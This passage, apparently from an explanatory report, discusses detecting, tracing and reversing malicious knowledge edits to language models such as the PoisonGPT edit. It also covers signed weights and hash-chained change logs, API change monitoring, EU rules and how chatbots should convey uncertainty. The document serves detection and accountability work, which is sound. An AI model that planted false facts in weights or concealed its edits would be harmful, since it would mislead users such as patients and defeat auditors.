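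ROME edits are relatively easy to recognise because the model gives the edited answer an unusually high probability. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) reports that in GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the answer was 4.5% for original facts and 87% for edited ones. In a newer Llama model, the difference was much smaller relative to the normal variation between facts.

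Even the best result would produce many false alarms in practice. On an even mix of edited and unedited facts, it corresponds to flagging about 97% of the edited facts and 1.4% of the others. If a hospital tested 10,000 facts, ten of which had been edited, the classifier would probably catch nearly all ten, but it would also flag about 140 unedited facts.

The hospital would also need to know which editing method to look for and which facts to test. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that such detectors need training for each editing method and don't generalise well to unfamiliar ones.

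### Tracing and reversing an edit

A hospital with no list of suspicious facts could start by examining the model's weights. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to identify the inserted answer from an edited weight matrix. They trained it on 600 edited matrices and tested it on others. With PoisonGPT, a successful trace would produce "Yuri Gagarin" but not the question about the moon. Guessing the kind of fact that had been edited was harder. With 30 kinds to choose from, a classifier was right 65% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 27% for Llama 3.

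To reverse an edit, they used the fact that we can write any weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, the simple kind that ROME adds:

$$W' = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^T + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^T + \dots + \sigma_r u_r v_r^T$$

The numbers $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ give the size of each term, from largest to smallest. An edit has to be strong to override the old answer, so it tends to appear among the first few terms. The method deletes those terms and keeps the rest.

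For example, suppose a matrix has 2, 1 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and an edit raises the 0.5 to 9. The edit is now the largest term, and deleting it leaves 2, 1 and 0. That removes the edit but doesn't bring back the original 0.5. In the experiments, too, it was easier to remove the new answer than to recover the old one.

The table gives the results for single ROME edits. The researchers tried deleting up to 15 terms, and the reversal columns use the number that worked best for each model.

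| Model | Inserted answer traced | Original output restored | Inserted answer still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 62.9% | 26.1% |

Deleting one term restored 87% of the outputs for GPT-2 XL but only 5% for Llama 3. A hospital without the original model would have trouble choosing how many terms to delete, because the researchers found the best number by comparing the results with the original outputs. They also compared only the next token. Llama 3 originally completed "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets" and, after the reversal, with "for the New York Jets", which would count as a success because both answers begin with "for".

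Results were worse for other editing methods. The tracing method identified 91% of inserted answers after MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5 and 66% after those to Mistral 7B, but under 3% after edits made with one newer method. When the researchers made 1,000 MEMIT edits at once, they could restore between 47% and 67% of the original outputs, depending on the model.

This kind of reversal also removes good edits along with bad ones. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to reverse 50 of 100 edits to a model while keeping the rest. With ROME edits to Mistral 7B, 84% of the outputs meant to be restored matched the original model's, and 90% of those meant to be kept stayed the same. With MEMIT edits to Llama 3, the figures were 59% and 55%. Someone also has to find the bad edits before the method can be used.

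Edits can be reversed because they can suppress an old fact without erasing it. For each model and editing method, Holmov and colleagues found a single set of weights, making up between 4.5% and 15.3% of an edited layer, that they could switch off to undo many different edits. Switching it off made the model prefer the original answer again for 68% to 82% of edits that they had not used to find it. Honest corrections probably also suppress old facts without erasing them, so a hospital that edits out a dangerous dose may still have that dose in its model's weights.

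Fine-tuning leaves traces too. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of fine-tuned models with that of the originals, including one model that had learned false claims about the FDA's approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. This comparison requires the original model. Slocum and colleagues' classifier missed some of the falsehoods they had implanted, even in an easier version of the test.

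If the hospital has kept its original weights, it doesn't need any of these reversal methods, because it can simply load the old file.

### Fingerprints, signatures and logs

A *fingerprint*, or hash, is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing any one of GPT-J's six billion weights changes the fingerprint, so we can treat two files with the same fingerprint as identical. A *digital signature* also shows who approved the file. The publisher signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the owner of the secret key signed exactly that file.

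If EleutherAI had signed GPT-J, anyone who checked the altered copy for EleutherAI's signature would have found that it didn't match. A fingerprint on the impostor's page would not have helped, because it would have matched the altered file. An honestly compressed copy also has a different fingerprint from the original, so each version needs its own signature. Users who checked that R1 1776 was genuine would have learned nothing about the compressed copy that again refused questions about China.

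A signature doesn't show how the publisher made the model. Huynh and Hardouin point out that publishing the training data and code isn't enough to prove this, because small random differences between computers make it practically impossible to reproduce the same weights. Their company planned a tool called AICert to provide cryptographic proof that particular data and code produced a particular model. This proof could expose an undisclosed edit, but it wouldn't show that the training data was accurate.

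A *change log* can record what changed and why, but a dishonest company can leave things out or rewrite old entries. To make rewriting detectable, the company can give each entry a fingerprint that depends on the one before it:

$$h_n = H(e_n, h_{n-1})$$

Here $e_n$ is the new entry, $h_{n-1}$ is the previous fingerprint, and $H$ is the program that computes fingerprints. If someone rewrites the twelfth entry, every fingerprint from the twelfth onward changes, and anyone who kept a copy of the latest one can detect the change. Each entry should also include the fingerprint of the model's weights after the change. An auditor could then detect an unrecorded edit by comparing the running model's fingerprint with the one in the last entry.

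*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) suggests that policymakers and model-sharing sites consider making "edit auditability" a standard requirement. Public logs would need an exception for corrections about private people, or an entry about Arve Hjalmar Holmen would repeat the false claim that he committed murder. An auditor could see the full entry while the public saw only its date and type.

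Published prompts let outsiders rerun a model with the same instructions, as *The New York Times* did with Grok, but they don't show whether or how the weights have changed. They also don't prove that the company is using the published text, and Grok's published prompts were incomplete.

### Asking the same question every hour

Users of a closed chatbot can't fingerprint its weights, but they can check for changes by asking it the same question over time. Version labels don't reliably show when a model has changed. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) cites earlier research that found ChatGPT's accuracy and style had changed while its label stayed the same.

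Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used about the shortest question possible. They sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and asked for one token in reply. With the token, these services also return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest replies. The numbers vary slightly from one request to the next, so the researchers compared averages from two periods:

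$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of different tokens, and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods. To check whether $S$ is larger than expected by chance, the test shuffles the replies between the periods many times and counts how often the shuffled data give an $S$ at least as large.

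They found 37 likely changes, most of which the providers had not disclosed. Monitoring one service this way would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. In tests on small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, although LoRA fine-tuning was harder to detect. The main limitation is that only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities.

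A positive result shows that something changed, but not what. The provider may have edited a fact, rewritten the system prompt or installed new chips. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), which takes an ordinary customer's viewpoint, also tests only whether a model has changed.

To find out which facts changed, testers have to ask about them repeatedly. Suppose a chatbot refuses to name the winner of the 2020 election one time in five. If testers ask 50 times a day, they should expect about 10 refusals a day, and nearly always between 4 and 17. If they get 30 one day, something has almost certainly changed. A single answer followed by a single refusal is very little evidence of a change. Monitoring America.gov this way would have given the public better evidence than reporters' scattered screenshots. The testers would have needed to space out their questions, because the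 site sometimes reused stored answers.

### Accurate records of bad changes

A complete record can still describe a bad decision. If a hospital edited its model to say that insulin raises blood sugar, it could sign the file, log the change and pass every check that the file matches the log. The CDC dated its revision of the autism page and published the new text, but doing so did not strengthen the evidence for the change.

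A classifier that recognises ROME edits will flag a correct update to a drug dose as readily as a false one. Youssef and colleagues describe a later detector that separates harmless updates from several malicious kinds. But somebody has to decide which training examples are harmless, and people will disagree about that when the evidence is disputed.

The fingerprints would show only that a log entry belonged to a particular model. A log is more useful if it also helps readers judge the change. The September 2022 entry on remdesivir, for example, could cite the trial behind the new advice and list the patient cases the updated model got wrong. A doctor could then dispute the evidence or notice that nobody had tested the model on patients using ventilators.

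### The European threshold for modified models

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document how they made them. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another company's model takes on these duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

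If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines instead use a third of $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other general-purpose model.

Editing one fact doesn't come close to the lower of these. In the timings that Youssef and colleagues cite, MEMIT took almost 170 seconds to change ten facts. A modern AI chip performing $10^{15}$ operations per second would do at most $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ in that time, and

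$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{3}\times 10^{23}}{1.7\times 10^{17}} \approx 200{,}000$$

The chip would have to run at full speed for more than a year to reach the threshold. Perplexity's retraining of R1 on 40,000 questions was almost certainly far below it too, and rewriting a system prompt takes no training.

The European Commission has good reason to set the threshold high, because thousands of small companies adapt models for ordinary purposes and full documentation would burden them heavily. Even above the threshold, a modifier must document only the changes and the new training data, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present and may revise its approach. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

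But computing power is a poor measure of how much a factual change matters. Editing a model to give a wrong drug dose takes seconds and could kill someone, even though a company could use a year's worth of computing just to improve the model's Portuguese. The guidelines interpret only the AI Act, so medical device and privacy law may still apply. A separate article of the Act will also require high-risk AI systems to resist deliberate tampering once it takes effect. Under these rules, someone who edits one fact in an open model and uploads it has no general duty to disclose the change.

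Youssef and colleagues propose a voluntary badge for people who declare which facts they changed in a model and how. Honest publishers would have a reason to use it, since the hosting site would display their models more prominently, but an attacker could leave an edit out of the declaration. The badge would therefore work better if the site also checked each declaration against the model. A legal duty to declare edits could depend on what people use the model for. A company that supplies a model to a hospital would then have to declare a changed dose, even if the change took very little computing power.

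## Telling users how settled the evidence is

A change log helps the people who audit a model, but few patients or parents will read one. They see only the answer, which can be worded just as confidently whether it rests on twenty trials or on a committee's opinion. If the answer included how strong the evidence was and how recent the advice was, they could judge how far to rely on it, and a later overwrite would surprise them less. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published instructions for their models to do something like this. It is less clear that models can do it, or that people understand caveats as intended.

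### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long document describing how the company wants the model to behave. Anthropic trains Claude on it, partly by having the model write practice conversations based on it, and wants all of Claude's other training and instructions to be consistent with it.

*The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the constitution's passage on calibration, under which Claude should base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when the result is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It also quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who recalled that several large firms had considered such a position a few years earlier and rejected it because conflict with the authorities was a business risk. YouTube took the opposite approach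 to the constitution's, with a policy of removing posts that contradicted the WHO.

A model that followed this passage would not have had to repeat in March 2020 that COVID-19 was not airborne, or to adopt the CDC's later doubts about vaccines and autism. But the passage doesn't specify how much evidence Claude needs before it departs from an official position, so outsiders can't tell in advance which positions it will reject. Leaving this open fits Anthropic's general approach, which is to explain its reasons and rely on the model's judgement, because rules can work badly in unforeseen situations. The company acknowledges that rules are more predictable and easier to test.

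The constitution also asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. This requires sincerity, but a sincere model could still be badly overconfident. A model is calibrated only if its confidence matches how often it is right.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives more specific rules on the same subject. On a factual question such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. When several views deserve discussion, it should give each attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidence. It should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does, and take more care when a mistake could do serious harm.

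Some examples concern outdated facts. If someone asks for the population of Paraguay, the model should search for a recent estimate, and it breaks the rule if it presents the 2022 census figure as current. Other examples concern excessive caution. If someone asks why one company wants to buy another, the model should give the reported reasons and add that neither company has confirmed them. It fails if it states a motive as fact or replies that everything is speculation.

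OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an update to the Spec on 18 August 2026. The update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the one in "Which vaccine causes autism?", and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

The two companies differ most over who can override these rules. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), only an explicit instruction can override the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity. But the 2025 Model Spec classifies the rule on expressing uncertainty as a guideline, which context alone can override. A business that gave its chatbot a brisk, confident tone might therefore lose the caveats without asking for their removal.

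A business can also order the model to give an untrue answer. In one of the Spec's examples, a company tells its chatbot to hide which model it runs on, and the correct response is for the chatbot to say it isn't sure. OpenAI warns that misleading people this way may break its usage policies, so users are protected by OpenAI's contract with the business rather than by the model's behaviour. Anthropic's constitution lets a business restrict what Claude talks about, but doesn't let it use Claude to endanger anyone's health or to give users false information that could deceive them.

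OpenAI promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT. An instruction like the one that made Grok ignore criticism of Musk and Trump would break that promise. But the public can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps the promise, because OpenAI was not among the developers that the Future of Life Institute found to disclose their system prompts in 2026.

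### When to hedge, and by how much

The Model Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible, but it doesn't settle when a model should hedge, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before.

Suppose a right answer scores 10 points if confident and 8 if hedged, no answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −4 if hedged and −12 if confident. Let $p$ be the chance that the model's answer is right. A confident answer then scores $10p - 12(1-p)$ on average, and a hedged one $8p - 4(1-p)$. The confident answer scores higher only when $p$ is above 80%, so the model should hedge below that, and below about 33% it should give no answer. For a drug dose, we might lower the score for a confident wrong answer to −42, and the model should then answer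 confidently only if it is more than 95% sure. Whoever sets these penalties in training decides how cautious the model sounds, because ranking the outcomes from best to worst does not determine the size of the penalties.

A model tells users more by stating a probability than by just hedging or not hedging. It is well calibrated if about 80% of the statements it makes with 80% confidence are true, and likewise at every other level. Researchers often score these probabilities with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better.

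Neuman and colleagues found that about 80% of the American heart associations' strongest recommendations still stood at their next revision.

| Stated confidence | Score if it stands | Score if it is overturned | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If $p$ is the true chance and $f$ the stated one, the expected score is

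$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

The term $p(1-p)$ comes from the uncertainty of the subject, and wording cannot reduce it. The term $(f-p)^2$ is the penalty for misstating the chance, and it is the same for overstating as for understating by the same amount. When the true chance is 80%, a model that claims 60% is penalized as much as one that claims certainty, so hedging everything is not safe.

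Calibration isn't enough to make a model useful. A model that gave every recommendation an 80% chance of standing would be perfectly calibrated if 80% of them stood, but it would not help a doctor decide which ones to check. Suppose half of the recommendations rest on several trials and have a 90% chance of standing, while the other half rest on expert opinion and have a 70% chance. Stating 90% and 70% improves the model's average score only slightly, from 0.16 to 0.15, but it shows the doctor which half is more likely to be wrong.

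The 2025 Spec advises models to avoid percentages by default and to use phrases such as "I think" or "if my information is up to date". This suits ordinary conversation, where a figure like 83% would suggest more precision than the model has. It also makes calibration harder to test, because someone first has to decide what probability "I think" stands for.

### How far OpenAI's models comply

In March 2026 OpenAI published a test of how well its models follow the Spec, using 596 short conversations that cover 225 clauses (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, read each reply alongside the Spec and a short note on what would count as compliance, then scored it from 1 to 7. It scored every reply five times, and the reply passed if the median was 6 or 7.

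| Model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models clearly do better than GPT-4o, although OpenAI revised the Spec after training the older models. The differences among the top models are less certain, because a score of 87% on 596 conversations has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points, and the highest-scoring model was also the grader. However, Guo and Wolfe checked the grading notes against human judgements of sample replies.

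These figures give little indication of how well the models express uncertainty. The test has fewer than three conversations per clause on average, and it uses simple everyday requests instead of attempts to mislead the model. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously because the conversations aren't weighted by importance, so a missing caveat about a drug counts the same as a reply in the wrong style. The test also measures compliance with the Spec, so a model could follow every clause about tone and emphasis while relying on an outdated guideline.

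OpenAI says its models fall short of the Spec because it usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of what they do, training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and no training covers every situation. It lists expressing calibrated uncertainty among the behaviours that may need their own training methods. Anthropic likewise warns readers of the constitution about the gap between its intentions and Claude's behaviour.

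### Whether models can tell strong evidence from weak

Instructing a model to match its confidence to the evidence assumes that the model can judge the evidence. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested 22 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on 20,611 short clinical claims whose evidence was graded high, moderate, low or very low.

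Tayebi Arasteh asked each model for a grade. A second grade came from training a simple program, called a linear estimator, to predict the grade from the model's internal vector at the end of the claim. Slocum and colleagues had used a similar approach to tell implanted falsehoods from truths.

When asked to grade a claim, the typical model chose the right grade 22.2% of the time, slightly worse than guessing among the four options. With eight worked examples, the figure fell to 21.8%. The estimator was right about 47% of the time. The main comparison excludes six models because they gave nearly every claim the same grade or didn't answer in the required form.

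The 47% is slightly below the 48.5% that a program would have scored by always answering "low", because almost half of the claims in the final test had that grade. The estimator's scores tended to rise with the true grade, which is better evidence for an internal signal. Their correlation was 0.34, where 1 is perfect. The grades that the models stated had almost no correlation with the true grade (−0.03).

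The signal may arise simply because weakly supported claims tend to use recognisable words. It came largely from the wording of the claims, and an estimator trained on some medical topics or grading systems did not work on others. The signal was also strongest in the smallest model and weakest in models trained to reason at length, the reverse of what we would expect from real understanding. These results don't support the conclusion that the models have knowledge of which evidence is weak but don't report it.

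The test was also hard, because about 96% of the graded claims were findings from single trials, and their grades depended on how each trial's risk of bias ranked against the others in the collection. A doctor who saw only the sentence, without the trial or the ranking, might do no better. The test included none of the leading commercial models, which may well be better at grading a familiar recommendation. Still, on claims with low or very low evidence, where a reader most needs a warning, the estimator beat the models' own answers by about 40 percentage points without examples and about 33 with them.

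The practical approach is for a hospital to load the guideline committee's own grade with each recommendation and have the model repeat it, instead of asking the model for a grade. Where no committee has graded a claim, a detector that estimates the strength of the evidence could help modestly. Given one weakly supported claim and one better supported claim, Tayebi Arasteh's detector ranked them correctly about 69% of the time. That is accurate enough to decide which claims a human should review first, but not to label advice for patients.

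Ordinary health answers often lack such warnings too. In a 2026 audit in *BMJ Open*, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 health questions to each of five chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The researchers judged about half of the 250 answers problematic, and about a fifth highly problematic. The chatbots answered confidently, with few caveats, and declined to answer only twice. The researchers had designed the questions to elicit bad advice, and they tested versions from early 2025, so the error rate can't be applied to an average question today. The uniform confidence is the more useful finding, because readers couldn't use an answer's tone to tell whether it was good.

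### What people make of a stated doubt

A model can be well calibrated and still leave its users overconfident. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

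The researchers then reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, measured by the probability it gave to its answer. When that probability was low, the explanation expressed doubt. People's estimates moved closer to the truth, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This supports OpenAI's preference for conversational phrases, as long as the phrases change with the model's confidence.

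The method is limited in medicine because a model's internal probability measures how likely the model is to give the expected answer, not how strong the evidence for a treatment is. In 2001, a model could have correctly assigned a probability near 1 to the claim that doctors recommended hormones to prevent heart disease, even though the observational studies behind that advice were weak.

People also understand the same phrase differently. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) asked people to interpret sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses "very likely" for a probability above 90%. Many readers took it to mean a much lower probability. Giving the number beside the phrase would avoid this, but it would go against OpenAI's default.

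Admitting doubt may reduce the public's trust less than companies and agencies might fear. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020). In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, readers saw figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some versions gave a single number, some added a range, and some added a statement that the true figure could be higher or lower. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

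A model should give a range when one exists. The Model Spec allows this for quantities. In its example about extinct large animals, "100-150 species" is an acceptable answer and "127 species" is not. A range from a published trial is also easier for a reader to check than a model's estimate of its own confidence.

Sounding certain carries its own risk, because the advice may later change. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022) tested this in an online experiment about COVID-19 vaccines with 328 British adults. Participants read a government representative's announcement about how well a vaccine worked, which either sounded certain or acknowledged uncertainty, and then read conflicting information. Trust in the government and willingness to be vaccinated fell further among those who read the certain announcement. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation, which is modest but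 large enough to matter across a population.

A rough calculation shows when a caveat preserves more trust than it loses. Suppose a caveat always reduces trust by a small amount, $h$, but prevents a larger loss, $s$, if the advice is later overturned. If the chance of that is 20%, the caveat gains trust on average when $0.2s > h$, or $s > 5h$. If the chance is only 1%, $s$ would have to be more than $100h$. So even a company that cared only about its reputation would have a reason to admit doubt about weakly supported advice, and much less reason to add a warning to everything.

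Neither experiment involved a chatbot, and both measured reactions within a single session. People who use a chatbot every day might learn to interpret its caveats correctly, or they might stop noticing them. A company could find out by asking its users how sure they are of an answer after reading different versions of it.

### An answer that shows its evidence

Suppose a healthy woman of 52 with severe hot flashes asks in December 2026 whether she should take hormones, and whether they would protect her heart as well. A good answer could read:

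> Hormone therapy is the leading treatment for severe hot flashes at your age, unless you have had a blood clot, a stroke, a heart attack or certain cancers. Many randomised trials provide strong evidence that it relieves them. ACOG, the main US body for gynaecologists, updated its advice in October 2026. I wouldn't recommend taking it just to protect your heart. In 2022, the US Preventive Services Task Force advised against using hormones to prevent disease, and rated its certainty as moderate. The US health department disagreed in November 2025, stating that women who start within ten years of menopause may cut their risk of heart disease by up to half. Results for such women in the largest trials are consistent with anything from half the usual risk to a slightly higher one. A large new trial of today's treatments in women your age could change this advice. In the main trial of a combined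 estrogen and progestin pill, about 8 more women in 10,000 developed breast cancer each year. Your doctor can tell you how your own history affects that risk.

The answer gives the recommendation first because the user has a decision to make. It then grades the evidence for each use of hormone therapy separately, because a single grade would be wrong for one of them. The moderate rating comes from the task force, so the user doesn't have to trust the model's own estimate of how strong the evidence is.

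The dates let her see when the advice may be out of date. If she finds the answer again in 2028, she can check whether ACOG or the task force has published anything since. If the model had written only "current guidelines recommend", she couldn't tell from the phrase how old the guidelines were.

Naming the health department also lets her check the disagreement. "Some experts disagree" could refer to a government agency, a group of researchers or a couple of individuals, and she would have no way to find their reasons. The answer leaves out the observational studies of the 1990s and the dispute over boxed warnings, which explain how doctors reached the present advice but wouldn't change what she should do. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that a longer answer might only make her more confident in it. If she asks why her mother's doctor gave the opposite advice, the model should tell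 her the history.

The sentence about a new trial helps the developer as well as the patient, because it specifies in advance what kind of evidence should lead to an overwrite. The FDA similarly expects a device maker to set its test limits before it sees the results. A large trial in women of her age would meet the condition, whatever its result. Another announcement based on the same studies would not, although the developer would still have to update any statement about what the department advises.

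An answer this detailed would be tiresome for most questions. Someone who asks who the pope is needs a name, and someone who asks what a passport costs needs the fee and perhaps the date it took effect. OpenAI's rule of thumb works well here because it limits stated doubts to those that would or should affect what the user does.

### False balance

A model that always names who disagrees can also mislead by creating *false balance*, which means presenting two sides as comparable when the evidence overwhelmingly favours one. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined coverage of climate change in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. They found that just over half of the articles gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, although scientists were far from evenly divided.

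Experiments have found that such coverage affects what readers believe. Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke (2013) had people read news articles about the claim that vaccines cause autism. Those who read an article presenting both sides became less certain that there was no link and more likely to think that experts disagreed. A balanced article can leave readers with a false belief even if every statement in it is accurate.

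Reporting how many experts are on each side doesn't fully solve the problem. Derek Koehler (2016) gave people the exact number of experts who agreed and disagreed with a claim. Those who also read a comment from an expert on each side judged expert opinion to be more divided than those who saw only the numbers. A chatbot that adds a paragraph of argument from each side could have the same effect, even if it first says that nearly all researchers agree.

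The Brier score penalizes understating how settled a claim is, just as it penalizes overconfidence. If a claim has a 99% chance of being true, a model that states 99% gets an expected score of about 0.01. A model that presents the question as evenly balanced, in effect stating 50%, gets 0.25. That is worse than the expected 0.20 for claiming certainty about the recommendation with an 80% chance of standing.

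Anthropic's constitution calls giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice" and counts it as a breach of honesty, according to thezvi. OpenAI tells its models to avoid "false neutrality" when no valid opposing view exists, and treats refusing to discuss a polarising event as a form of agenda. By that standard, America.gov's refusals to name the winner of the 2020 election were not neutral.

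OpenAI's Model Spec could still lead a model to give a poor answer to someone who resists the evidence. In one example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the model replies that scientists disagree but that it isn't there to persuade anyone. That reply does no harm when the subject is the shape of the Earth, but a parent about to refuse a measles vaccine should also hear what measles can do to a child. The Spec provides some grounds for telling them, because it forbids withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding. The model can explain the risk once, clearly, and then leave the decision to the parent.

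On vaccines and autism, a good answer would have a different shape from the one about hormones:

> No. Large studies have found no link between autism and the MMR vaccine, or between autism and the aluminium in other vaccines. Researchers have tested some infant vaccines less directly. The CDC has questioned the finding of no link on its website since November 2025, but no new evidence prompted the change.

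The answer mentions the CDC in one sentence, after the conclusion, because a parent may have seen the agency's page and wonder why the chatbot disagrees. The model shouldn't explain the agency's case at equal length unless the parent asks. If they do, it should be accurate and include the agency's fair point about vaccines that researchers have tested less.

Somebody still has to decide which disagreements deserve a paragraph and which deserve a sentence. A useful test is whether the evidence is consistent with an answer that would change a person's decision. Counting the dissenters isn't enough, since a government department takes the minority position in both examples. For women who start hormones early, the plausible effects on the heart run from a large benefit to a slight harm, and a woman might reasonably choose differently at each end. For the MMR vaccine, even the largest increase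 in autism consistent with the Danish results is tiny, and would hardly justify leaving a child unprotected against measles.

This test depends on the evidence, so an official label can't settle it either way. Despite the WHO's "FACT" post of March 2020, a model applying the test would have told users that airborne spread was an open question and that opening a window was an easy precaution in the meantime.
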